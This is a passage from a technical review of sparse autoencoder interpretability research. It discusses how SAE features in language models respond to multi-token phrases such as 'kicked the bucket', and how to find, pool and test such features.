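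Two models, two datasets and three scoring techniques gave 12 cases. When only the selected tokens remained, pairs of spans were best at preserving the classifier's prediction in 7 cases, compared with 3 for single tokens. When the selected tokens were removed, single tokens were best at changing the prediction in 7 cases, pairs of tokens in 5 and pairs of spans in none. Sun and colleagues explain that spans often include words that don't contribute to the prediction. Pairs of spans agreed better with human explanations than single tokens did, and in 9 cases they were the most useful for training another model to imitate the classifier.

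These results are only indirectly relevant to phrase features. The study didn't test SAE features or models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT. It only scores pairs that connect two different parts of the input, such as a claim and its evidence, so it would not score the interaction between "New" and "York" inside one sentence. It also scores a pair of spans by averaging the scores of the token pairs between them. This average can miss an effect that requires three or more tokens at once, even though the explanation consists of whole phrases.

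### Interactions and SAE features

No published study appears to apply these interaction indices to tokens to explain the activation of SAE features. The formulas would allow it, since f can be either a feature's activation or the probability of an answer.

No single token activates the "Despite" feature in *From Input to Output*, so when the feature is active on a token after "Despite", the interaction between tokens equals the entire activation. The experiment covered one feature and used short artificial prompts, but it didn't need a complicated index to measure the interaction.

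*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) explains an SAE feature through interactions between other SAE features. It uses small language models whose MLPs output a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so researchers can read the interactions directly from the weights. One output feature, called "not-good", is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words more likely. It activates when an input feature that represents a negation occurs together with one that makes negative words such as "bad" more likely. Either input feature alone has almost no effect.

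This is a clear example of a feature that needs two others at once, but those two are features at a single position, not tokens. The researchers say they cherry-picked the example. An approximation based on the two most important patterns in the interaction weights correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, so even this example is not fully explained. The weights of standard MLPs also can't be read this exactly.

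Some similar-sounding work concerns different interactions. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of features to the SAE's decoder, and one such product combines features for "coffee" and "star" in texts about Starbucks. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) describes each feature by a graph connecting tokens that often occur together near its strong activations. Two tokens can occur together without having any joint effect. For example, "the" and "of" would be connected in many of these graphs, whether or not the feature depends on them.

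A measure from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, could be adapted to phrases. They keep or remove random subsets of a prompt's 16 most active features, fit the model's behaviour as a sum of the features' separate effects, and measure the share of variation left unexplained. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share is only about 2%. Taking pairs of features into account improved predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task.

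If we randomly keep or remove tokens instead, we can apply the same measure to a feature that is active only when all n tokens of a phrase are present. The best possible sum of token scores then explains n / (2ⁿ − 1) of the variation in the feature's value, which is 67% for two tokens, 43% for three and 16% for five. No method of scoring tokens can exceed this share, which shrinks as the phrase gets longer. Like the score from Singhvi and colleagues, the measure ignores the sign of the interaction, so the best sum would also explain 67% for the topic feature that needs only one of its two words.

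### Finding where a phrase begins and ends

So far we have assumed that we know which tokens belong to the phrase. In practice, we have to find them. A text of 20 tokens has 210 contiguous spans but 1,048,576 subsets, so it is realistic to test every span but hardly every subset. The aim is to find the shortest span that preserves the activation when we keep it and abolishes the activation when we remove it:

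1. Choose a position where the feature is active and record its value there.
2. For each span, replace everything outside it with neutral text and record the value at the same position.
3. Restore the text, replace only the span, and record the value again.
4. Select the shortest span that preserves at least 90% of the original value when kept and leaves at most 10% when removed.

This takes up to 420 runs for 20 tokens. The rule that Foote and colleagues used for neurons requires only half of the activation to survive, as does a version for SAE features that Shu and colleagues describe. Neither includes a removal test.

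Suppose a feature has a value of 10 on "of" in "They judged it on the basis of", and the two tests give these made-up results:

| Span | Value when kept | Value when removed |
|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0 | 0 |
| "on the" | 0 | 6 |
| "basis of" | 6 | 0 |
| "the basis of" | 7 | 0 |
| "on the basis of" | 10 | 0 |
| "it on the basis of" | 10 | 0 |

A 50% threshold would again cut the phrase to "basis of", while a 90% threshold selects "on the basis of". Both thresholds are arbitrary, so publishing the values is better than publishing only the selected phrase. If the activation rises gradually as the span grows, the phrase may not have a sharp boundary.

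In this example, the removal test adds no information, because removing any span that includes "of" switches the feature off. It matters when a text contains more than one sufficient cause, like the text that mentions both Manhattan and Brooklyn, because only the removal test reveals the second cause. The shortest span that passes both tests then runs from one mention to the other and includes all the unrelated words between them, so we should list the two mentions as separate causes.

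Judging spans only by how much they preserve also unfairly favors longer ones, since the whole text always preserves 100%. This is why the procedure selects the shortest span. Sun and colleagues addressed the same problem by comparing explanations with equal numbers of tokens. However, adding words can reduce the activation. Feature 4542, for example, was less active on "then it is" than on "It is".

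### What to put in place of the missing words

The results of all these methods depend on what replaces the removed words. Suppose the toy feature is 1 on "New York" and 0.8 on "New Orleans". If we replace "York" with padding, the interaction is 1. If we replace it with "Orleans" and the other values stay at 0, the interaction is 1 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = 0.2. Both results are correct. The first shows that the feature needs a word after "New", and the second shows that it responds similarly to these two cities. An interaction score is therefore incomplete unless the replacement is stated.

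Baniecki and colleagues tried several ways of masking words in a model that connects text and images, and found that their results were robust to the choice. The same may not hold for SAE features, because a small change can push a feature below its threshold.

Removing words can also produce text unlike anything the model saw in training. Sun notes that such tests may change the kind of input the model receives or remove useful context. A feature might then switch off because the text has become strange, even if the removed words had nothing to do with the feature. Interactions are especially prone to this error because three of the four values used to calculate them come from altered texts. If each of those three values is wrong by 0.2, the interaction can be wrong by as much as 0.6.

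One safeguard is to remove other spans of the same length and compare the results. If the activation falls by 30% no matter which four tokens we remove, that fall is not evidence about the phrase in particular. Replacing the phrase with other natural text also helps, but the replacement can preserve too much of the meaning. A feature for reasons and justifications might stay active when "on the grounds of" replaces "on the basis of", which would make the original phrase look unimportant. Several replacements are therefore best, including some that fit the sentence grammatically but have a different meaning.

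Contiguous spans also don't suit expressions with gaps, such as "either … or". In "Either Socrates is mortal or not", a feature that activates on "or" after an earlier "either" would yield the span "Either Socrates is mortal or". We can shorten this span by replacing the middle words one at a time and keeping each replacement if the feature stays active. This takes only three more runs and leaves "Either … or".

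Alternatively, we can search for two separate spans from the start. A text of 20 tokens has 5,985 such pairs, which is a lot to test for one feature but far fewer than the text's million or so subsets of tokens. This search can find expressions with one gap, but an expression with two gaps, such as "from … to … via", would need a search over three spans, which has 54,264 combinations.

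## What changes when features are learned from whole passages instead of single tokens?

The methods so far start from a feature with a value at every token and search for the phrase behind it. The alternative is to give the feature one value for a whole stretch of text, so that no single highlighted token can mislead anyone. Several research groups did this in 2026, but they mostly wanted features for meaning instead of particular words, so we learn less about phrases from their results than we might expect.

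### Combining the values of ordinary features

The option that takes the least compute is to keep the existing SAE and combine its values afterwards. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run a text through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest value that each of the SAE's 65,536 features reaches on any token. This method, usually called max pooling, produces one list of numbers per text, however long the text is.

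The first section also uses this highest value to define a phrase feature, so the feature keeps its full strength in such a list wherever the phrase occurs.

Jiang and colleagues compare collections of texts by counting how many texts activate each feature. This method used between a half and an eighth as many tokens as having language models look for the differences. They also searched the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, and found that the model had learned to write "I hope it is correct" in response to maths prompts with a particular format. So pooled features can help researchers find a fixed phrase. But any mistakes in the features' labels carry over to the pooled results. If a feature for "under someone's belt" is labelled "belt", a collection full of articles about leather belts will appear to hardly mention belts.

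Researchers can also add up a feature's values, average them, or average the model's vectors before applying the SAE. These methods have very different effects on phrase features and topic features. Suppose a 128-token passage contains "on the basis of" once. A feature that responds to this phrase has a ReLU input of 6 at "of" and −2 at the other 127 tokens, while a feature that responds to the passage's topic has a ReLU input of 1 at every token.

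| What we calculate | Phrase feature | Topic feature |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the feature's values | 6 | 1 |
| Sum of the values | 6 | 128 |
| Average of the values | 0.05 | 1 |
| Feature's value for the averaged vector | 0 | 1 |

The phrase disappears in the last row because averaging the token vectors also averages the sums inside the ReLU. The average is (6 − 2 × 127) / 128, or about −1.94, which the ReLU turns into 0.

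### Turn-averaged SAEs

An SAE trained on averaged vectors could learn a lower threshold and still detect the phrase, but training would put little pressure on it to do so. Averaging over 128 tokens reduces something that the model represents at only one token to 1/128 of its original strength. Because the training loss squares the error, leaving it out adds only 1/16,384 as much to the loss as leaving out something equally strong at every token.

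Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use this effect deliberately and compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from a signal. They take conversations between people and chatbots, run them through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and average the vectors over each turn, meaning one message from either side. The SAE then learns to reconstruct the average x̄:

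loss = ‖x̄ − decoder(encoder(x̄))‖²

Apart from its input, the SAE is ordinary. It has 32,768 features, and an average of 128 are active per turn. The average turn in the training data has about 170 tokens.

In one example of what such features can add, a chatbot had written, "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95." The token-level SAE had active features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had one for "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". No single word is wrong on its own, so highlighting one would hardly suggest this description. But Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast.

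For a broader comparison, Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, judged the features' descriptions in 2,000 turns. In one test, it had to pick which of ten texts matched a list of descriptions. In another, it had to pick which of two lists described a turn more completely.

| Features | Right text out of ten | Completeness comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
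| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Distinctive wording raises scores on the matching test, so we should expect token-level features to win it, especially with max pooling. Wording can't raise completeness scores in the same way, because the judge saw a summary instead of the turn itself, and the model that wrote the summary was told not to quote or paraphrase the text. A feature that correctly identified "on the basis of" would therefore have contributed little to completeness.

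The completeness results also depend on how researchers prompt the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the opening of the judge's answer, the turn-averaged features won 49.1% of comparisons, no better than chance. In three other set-ups, including one without the supplied opening, these features won between 62.7% and 83.1%. They also scored highest on a separate measure based on the similarity between descriptions and summaries, but by small margins.

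The "nested" SAE in the table is an attempt to get both kinds of feature from one model. All its features together reconstruct the vector at each token, while the first half must also reconstruct the turn's average:

loss = Σ_t ‖x_t − decoder(encoder(x_t))‖² + α‖x̄ − decoder_h(encoder_h(x̄))‖²

The subscript h means that only the first half of the features take part, and α sets the weight of the second task. The nested SAE reconstructs both averages and single tokens well, with errors of 0.116 and 0.167. The token-level SAE's error on single tokens is only slightly lower, at 0.162. The pure turn-averaged SAE has an error of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from always guessing zero.

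The second half of the nested SAE's features could include phrase features, since they don't have to describe the whole turn. But when Der and colleagues added up each feature's values over a turn and kept the top 128, about 99% of those came from the first half. Finding phrases with a nested SAE would therefore require looking at the second half separately.

### Chunk-level SAEs

Chunk-level SAEs, which Wang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, also learn from averaged vectors but use ordinary text. They divide documents into pairs of neighbouring chunks, each between 32 and 512 tokens long. Qwen3.5-9B-Base processes each chunk separately, so the vectors in one contain no information from the other. If μ_A and μ_B are the average vectors of the two chunks, there are three training objectives:

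- Mean-Chunk reconstructs μ_A from μ_A.
- Cross-Chunk predicts μ_B from μ_A, and the reverse.
- Joint-Chunk does both with one set of features. In the main comparison, reconstruction has 80% of the weight and prediction 20%.

Cross-Chunk is the least suitable for phrases. Knowing that "on the basis of" occurs in one chunk helps little in predicting the next, while knowing the topic usually helps a lot. Mean-Chunk training rewards representing wording to some extent, because the wording affects the average that has to be reconstructed.

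Wang and colleagues describe and score the features using passages of exactly 128 tokens. They tell the describing model that each passage is "one indivisible activation unit" and ask it to name a shared topic, domain, style, intent or function in at most 30 words. It must not look for a trigger token and must leave out "incidental words". A judging model then receives the description with four passages that activate the feature and four that don't. It must not search for a single trigger token or a string of text.

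But the researchers gave the same instructions for the token-level SAEs in their comparison. If a token-level feature represented "on the basis of", the describing model would have to propose something like "legal and administrative reasoning". Even if it named the phrase, the judge had instructions not to search for it. The scores therefore measure how easily each kind of SAE's features can be described by theme, not how accurate the features are.

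The census of 1,000 randomly chosen features per SAE has a similar limitation. For each feature, a judge saw ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document. The feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no rule about wording or formatting could fully explain the pattern. About 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features passed, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level SAE. With 1,000 features each, chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

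However, the judge's instructions list fixed phrases among the surface rules, so a feature that responds perfectly to "on the basis of" fails the census, as does a feature with no recognisable pattern. The percentages combine both kinds of failure, so they don't show whether averaging replaced useless features or good phrase features.

Wang and colleagues have more direct evidence that their features don't depend on particular words. For each SAE, they selected a feature that detects backtracking, then had a language model rewrite the test passages without the usual cues, such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The rewriting also removed words that the token-level features had responded to, so their poor results are partly due to the test's design. Wang and colleagues defend this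 design by arguing that real passages may lack such words too. A feature that still responds when all its typical words are removed is good for detecting backtracking, but it can't be used to detect a particular phrase.

Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document among 749 candidates. It ranked the right passage in its top five in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE. The researchers again chose pairs of passages that share few words.

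### Features that stay active over several tokens

The "best token-level SAE" in that test was a Temporal SAE, which has a value at every token but encourages some of these values to change slowly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for meaning and context and train them with an additional contrastive loss. For the token at position t, one half of this loss is

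−log [exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1}^j))]

Here z_t is the list of reserved feature values, and s measures the similarity of two such lists. The sum in the denominator includes tokens from other texts in the batch. The loss is small when a token's features resemble those of the token before it more than those of unrelated tokens. Without the comparison to unrelated tokens, features that never changed would minimize the loss.

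In Gemma-2-2B, a Temporal SAE's reserved features changed less from token to token than the features of two standard SAEs, and the Temporal SAE reconstructed almost as well. Simple classifiers were also better at identifying a text's subject from a Temporal SAE's features. But in their census, Wang and colleagues found that high-level features were no more common in a Temporal SAE than in the standard one. The two findings may be compatible, because the census samples all features equally and most features in a Temporal SAE have no contrastive loss.

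A phrase feature would fit badly among the reserved features because the contrastive loss discourages sharp changes between neighbouring tokens, and the New York feature has to jump from 0 at "New" to a high value at "York". Such a feature can still appear among the other 80%. In an experiment with a small Pythia model, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a randomly chosen earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour. This made it easier to tell which text a token came from but harder to tell its part of speech, so there seems to be some trade-off between capturing context and capturing the properties of individual words.

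It may be better not to decide in advance which features should last. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give every feature its own memory:

h_t = λh_{t−1} + (1 − λ)a_t

In this formula, a_t is the feature's ordinary value at the token, h_t is the value used for reconstruction, and training determines λ. A feature with λ = 0 has no memory, while one with λ close to 1 changes slowly. Most features ended up with short memories and a few with very long ones.

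The memory only runs forwards, which is the wrong direction for displaying a phrase. If a feature with λ = 0.5 has an activation of 10 at the last word of "on the basis of" and is inactive elsewhere, h is 5 at "of", 2.5 at the next word and 1.25 at the word after that. The highlighting would spread to the words after the phrase and leave out "on the basis".

Luo and colleagues also found that after a feature in an ordinary SAE activates, the model's later vectors still point somewhat further in that feature's direction than usual. A phrase could therefore leave traces at many tokens, and averaging those tokens would lose less of it than our calculation suggests. These traces fade faster in sequences stitched together from unrelated sentences, so they depend partly on the document staying on one subject. They should therefore help a feature for a topic more than one for "on the basis of".

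### Multi-token transcoders

None of these SAEs represents the step in which information from "New" reaches "York". *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes multi-token transcoders, which do represent this step. A multi-token transcoder reads the full text and imitates either the output of an attention layer or the model's state after a complete layer with both attention and MLP, rather than an MLP alone.

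Each feature first gets a value f(x_s) at every source position s, just as in an SAE. Then the transcoder moves these values to other positions, using a weighted combination of the original model's attention heads:

g(t) = Σ_s [Σ_h c_h a_h(t, s)] f(x_s)

Each feature has its own weights c_h, which stay the same in every text, while the attention weights a_h(t, s) come from the model. A decoder then uses the values g(t) to predict the layer's output.

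In the earlier example, a head gives "New" a weight of 0.6 when the current word is "York" and 0.1 when it is "Jersey". If the feature has a value of 5 at "New" and uses only this head with c = 1, it delivers 3 to "York" and 0.5 to "Jersey". One feature can thus represent a joint effect of two words. Researchers can also display the feature's values at both ends, which would show "New" as the source and "York" as the destination.

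Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on a model with 18 layers. Many features had interpretable attention patterns. One attends to items that break a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Others attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, though the researchers don't know why. When they limited each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that several heads together can do more to join split words than the sum of their separate effects.

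The transcoder takes the attention weights from the original model, so it can't be used to explain why the head attends more to "New" from "York" than from "Jersey". For a phrase, that may be the most important thing to explain. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting, and they report no test on fixed expressions.

### What a span of two to five tokens would need

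Even the shortest chunks in Wang and colleagues' training data are 32 tokens long, eight times the length of "on the basis of" if each word is one token. Dividing the text into adjacent four-token chunks would not be enough, because a four-token phrase would fit exactly into one chunk only a quarter of the time. An SAE for phrases should therefore use overlapping windows, one ending at every token. The language model should also process the full text first, because running it on four tokens alone would remove the context that shows how the phrase is used.

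Averaging over four tokens would do less damage than averaging over 128, but it would still blur the word order. Some information about order would remain, since the vector at "York" already contains information about "New". The problem is more obvious with fixed word vectors, which are the same in every context. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2015) averaged such vectors for phrases from Wikipedia and trained an autoencoder to recover the original words. Under this method, "boat house" and "house boat" have the same average.

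To preserve the order, we could give each position in the window its own weights:

f(t) = ReLU(w_0 · x_t + w_1 · x_{t−1} + w_2 · x_{t−2} + w_3 · x_{t−3} + b)

A model that learns features from windows of several tokens would be a kind of crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that finds shared features in several vectors at once. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) mentions that these vectors can come from different positions in a text, although the study itself combines vectors from two models. For windows of four tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the input would have 16,384 numbers instead of 4,096. Phrases differ in length, so we would probably need separate windows for two, three, four and five tokens, or about four windows per token of text.

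Common single words would also cause trouble, because each "the" appears in four windows of four tokens, once in each position, and the SAE could waste features on all four cases. The lookup table from Dooms and Wilhelm might help by leaving the features to represent only what the tokens contribute in combination. Subtracting the reconstruction of an ordinary SAE would be a mistake, because this would also remove existing phrase features such as feature 4542.

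No published study appears to have trained an SAE on windows of two to five tokens from a language model, and it isn't clear how much this would help. The model often already combines information from the earlier tokens at the last position, so the SAE might learn large weights for x_t and near-zero weights for the earlier positions. It would then be an ordinary SAE that highlights the whole window instead of one token, whether or not the feature depends on the whole window.

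Another approach starts with a chosen phrase instead of searching for one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) places the phrase in a standard prompt and derives a single vector for it from the model's states after the phrase. Researchers can then score this vector alongside those for single vocabulary items. The method works with any list of phrases and doesn't need an SAE, but it can't discover phrases that aren't on the list.

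## How can one test that a feature responds to the phrase and not to its parts?

To choose between descriptions of a feature, we need texts for which the descriptions predict different activations. The passages that activate a feature most strongly rarely include such texts. If all of these passages contain "kicked the bucket", the descriptions "bucket", "kicked the bucket" and "dying" may fit them equally well. We therefore have to write other texts and measure the feature's activations on those.

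### A test set for "kick the bucket"

"Kick the bucket" is an informal way of saying "die", but the words can also describe a foot hitting a bucket. Suppose a feature is active on "bucket" in "After a long illness, my uncle kicked the bucket". The table shows how five hypothetical features would respond to this text and seven others:

| Text | Word "bucket" | Exact phrase | Idiom | Meaning "to die" | Topic of illness and death |
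|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a long illness, my uncle kicked the bucket | active | active | active | active | active |
| In the dark barn, my uncle kicked the bucket | active | active | – | – | – |
| My uncle bought a bucket | active | – | – | – | – |
| The bucket kicked my uncle | active | – | – | – | – |
| My uncle kicked the door and dropped the bucket | active | – | – | – | – |
| My uncle kicked the basket | – | – | – | – | – |
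| My uncle passed away | – | – | – | active | active |
| After a long illness, my uncle went home | – | – | – | – | active |

To test whether a feature responds to the idiom "kicked the bucket", we also measure its activation on four comparison sentences. If it activates on "bought a bucket", it is responding to the word "bucket". If it activates when someone literally kicks a bucket in a barn, it is responding to the phrase even without the idiomatic meaning. Activation on "passed away" shows a response to the meaning in other words, and activation on "went home" after an illness shows a response to the topic. We record the highest activation after the opening clause, so a response to the word "illness" itself doesn't count.

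The remaining texts test for features that have no column in the table. A feature that needs "kicked" and "bucket" in any arrangement would be active on the reordered and separated versions. A feature for the word "kicked", or for kicking any object, would be active on "kicked the basket".

The clue to the literal or figurative meaning has to come before "bucket". A later mention of a funeral can't affect the feature's value at that token.

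In practice, activations are seldom all or nothing. Suppose the feature reaches 10 in the illness sentence, 6 in the barn sentence, 1 on "bought a bucket" and 0 on "passed away". The phrase clearly matters more than the word "bucket", but the 6 is ambiguous. The feature may respond partly to the wording alone, or the model may still partly represent the idiomatic meaning despite the barn. A sentence that almost rules out the idiom would help distinguish these explanations, such as "The farmer swung his boot at the row of pails and kicked the bucket".

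One paraphrase isn't enough either. "Passed away" is polite, while "kicked the bucket" is flippant, so a feature for flippant ways of mentioning death would be inactive on "passed away" but active on "croaked". Each row needs several versions so that we don't mistake an odd effect of one sentence, like that of "stitial" on feature 4542, for evidence about the phrase.

### Inserting trigger words into unrelated text

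Researchers can automate part of this test by taking the words on which a feature is most active and inserting them into other texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* with features that seem to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had identified such features by checking which ones were more active on texts with step-by-step reasoning than on other texts. But reasoning texts also contain more of certain words, such as "wait" and "let", so a feature for one of those words could look like a reasoning feature.

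The study covers 22 configurations, which differ in the model, the layer, the reasoning texts or the selection method. In each, the researchers selected up to 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text. Their main measure was Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation

Each text's score is the feature's highest value on any of its tokens. The researchers then found the single tokens and the sequences of two or three tokens that activated the feature most on average. They inserted three single tokens, two pairs or one three-token sequence into ordinary texts of 64 tokens, and calculated d again, this time between altered and unaltered texts. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and counted only the one with the largest effect.

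The results varied a lot between models. These are the percentages of features in four of the configurations that used reasoning about maths problems:

| Model and layer | d of 0.8 or more | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
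| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Ma, Liang and colleagues summarise their findings as 45% to 90% of the candidates activating after the insertion. That range covers the 14 main configurations, and including the other eight widens it to 43% to 96%.

However, these figures include every effect of at least 0.2. If the values followed a normal distribution, a random altered text would have a higher value than a random unaltered one only 56% of the time for an effect of 0.2, and 71% of the time for an effect of 0.8. In the main configurations, between 23% and 66% of the features had an effect of at least 0.8.

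The mean can also make the effect look stronger than it is. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 that the features reached on reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning texts. A minority of very large values probably produces much of the apparent match.

The comparison is with unaltered texts, so some of the increase could come from altering the text in any way. Inserting three random words would show how much.

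For phrases, comparing the effects of single tokens and longer sequences would be more useful than keeping only the strongest effect. Suppose a feature is active only on "bucket", and only when the word completes "kicked the bucket". Inserting all three words would activate the feature and inserting "bucket" alone would not, but the study would still call it "token-driven", the same as a feature for the single word. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, placing single tokens at the start of the text worked best for 69.7% of the features, so most of them probably didn't need an exact phrase. A feature for "on the basis of" could even be put in the group with no clear effect, because none of the inserted sequences had more than three tokens.

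There is also a theoretical reason to expect features for wording more often than for meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues analyse an idealised SAE whose input vectors have two parts. One part represents a recurring cue, such as "wait", and always points in the same direction. The other represents everything that varies with how a writer expresses the reasoning, and is spread over many directions. The SAE's penalty shrinks the component in each direction by a fixed amount and sets any component smaller than that amount to zero.

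For example, suppose both parts have a length of about 1, the variable part is spread over 100 directions, and the fixed amount is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, keeping 64% of its squared length. The variable part's components are typically only 0.1, so most of them become zero and it keeps about 1.2% of its squared length.

A fixed phrase varies as little in wording as a single word does, so the same argument suggests that an SAE is more likely to learn a feature for "kicked the bucket" than one for all the ways of saying that someone died. But the calculation assumes directions that don't overlap and that match the data perfectly, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in real SAEs.

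### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that don't respond to the inserted tokens might still depend on wording. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested up to 20 of them per configuration with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. Gemini saw a feature's top tokens and some activating passages with the value at each token, and proposed an explanation. Over up to ten rounds, it then looked for two kinds of counterexample, writing five candidates for each kind per round:

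- Texts that fit the explanation but contain no reasoning. These counted if they reached more than half of the feature's highest value on the reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases of activating passages that keep the reasoning but change the wording. These counted if they stayed below 5% of that value.

The search stopped early once it found three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else.

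Feature 163 in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B is active in passages such as "Initially, I need to examine the steps". According to Gemini, it responds to a statement of purpose followed by words like "first", "then" and "must". Advice to tourists on crossing a jungle to reach a temple activated it, but paraphrases of the original passages without this construction did not. The construction resembles a phrase with gaps, like "either … or". The published counterexamples contain most of the construction's parts at once, so we would have to remove "first", "then" and "must" separately to see which are needed to activate the feature.

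The injection test used only tokens from the reasoning texts, so it could have missed a simple trigger that was rare there. Feature 13118 from the same layer may be an example. It activated on instructions to wrap plates "separately" and cushion cups "individually", although neither word occurs in the three published excerpts from its activating passages. Inserting "separately" into an unrelated sentence would test whether that word alone activates the feature.

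A search for failures is also a very strict test. Even if a feature stayed active on 90% of paraphrases, 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of finding at least three failures. In practice, the failure rate seems to have been much higher than 10%. Ma, Liang and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of those searches ended within two rounds. Measuring the share of paraphrases that fail would be more informative than showing that three failures exist.

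Some of the paraphrases also change more than the wording. In one activating passage, the writer says "I need to examine the provided numbers" and then works out how many stickers Jane has left. The feature does not activate on the paraphrase, which explains the subtraction impersonally, without anyone planning what to do next. That is the correct result if the feature represents a person planning their next step. We should check that a paraphrase preserves what a description mentions before using it to reject that description.

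### Close negatives

Better counterexamples also improve the tests for scoring descriptions. As with the label "belt", random texts often fail to expose an overly broad description. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead uses close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

Suppose all 20 inactive texts in our earlier detection example were about leather belts. A judge that applied the label "belt" literally would mark them all as active, so its balanced accuracy would drop from nearly 100% to 50%. With the label "under someone's belt", it would still classify every text correctly.

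A test for phrases should include sentences that don't activate the feature but resemble the activating ones, some in wording and others in meaning. If a feature activates on "he kicked the bucket" but not on "he bought a bucket", the label "bucket" is wrong. If it doesn't activate on "he passed away" either, the label "dying" is also wrong. The label "bucket" could still pass a test whose non-activating sentences were similar only in meaning.

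Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also argue that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and neglect features that respond to several things. They split descriptions into structured components and refine them step by step in a tree, and report that both changes improve the explanations. A similar format could suit phrases. For feature 4542, "is" and the preceding "it" could each be a separate component. "Bucket", "kicked the bucket" and "dying" could be separate branches until the test texts rule some out. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, use an AI agent to explain features, as an active process rather than a single pass over the examples.

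### Responses to similar texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) take 15 activating examples per feature, shorten each to the active token and ten tokens on either side, and have GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. The test uses no description of the feature, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

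They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the generated texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human raters confirmed that the texts were suitable. Without knowing which texts were which, they rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

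These results are harder to interpret for phrase features. If every example contains "under my belt" and GPT-4.1-mini writes new texts about gaining experience without using the phrase, a feature for the phrase should stay inactive. It would then get a low score even though it responds perfectly to the phrase, and raters who look mainly at the meaning might not notice that the phrase is missing. If the new texts all repeat the phrase, the score is high, but we still don't know whether the feature needs the whole phrase or just "belt".

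Asking for two sets of texts would solve much of this problem. The first would keep the expression but change the subject, and the second would keep the meaning but avoid the original words. A feature for the exact phrase should respond only to the first set.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much wording a feature's activating examples share. In 18.0% of pairs of examples, the last two tokens up to and including the active one were the same, and in 3.7% the last five were. If the pairs were spread evenly over the features, at most 18% of the features could require a fixed two-token sequence ending at the active token. The true share is probably lower, because examples can also match by chance.

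This sample isn't representative of all features. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often became inactive when the examples were shortened, which removed 79% of the features in the largest SAEs. Shortened examples usually still contain the whole of a short phrase, since they keep the ten tokens before the active one. A feature that depends on the topic of a whole page is more likely to be excluded.

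Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which could also explain this difference.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one is active instead. A feature for dying might be active on "passed away" and "croaked" but inactive on "kicked the bucket" because the idiom has its own feature. When a meaning feature is inactive on one expression, we should check which other features are active there before we reject its description.

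### Comparing with a model that has learned nothing

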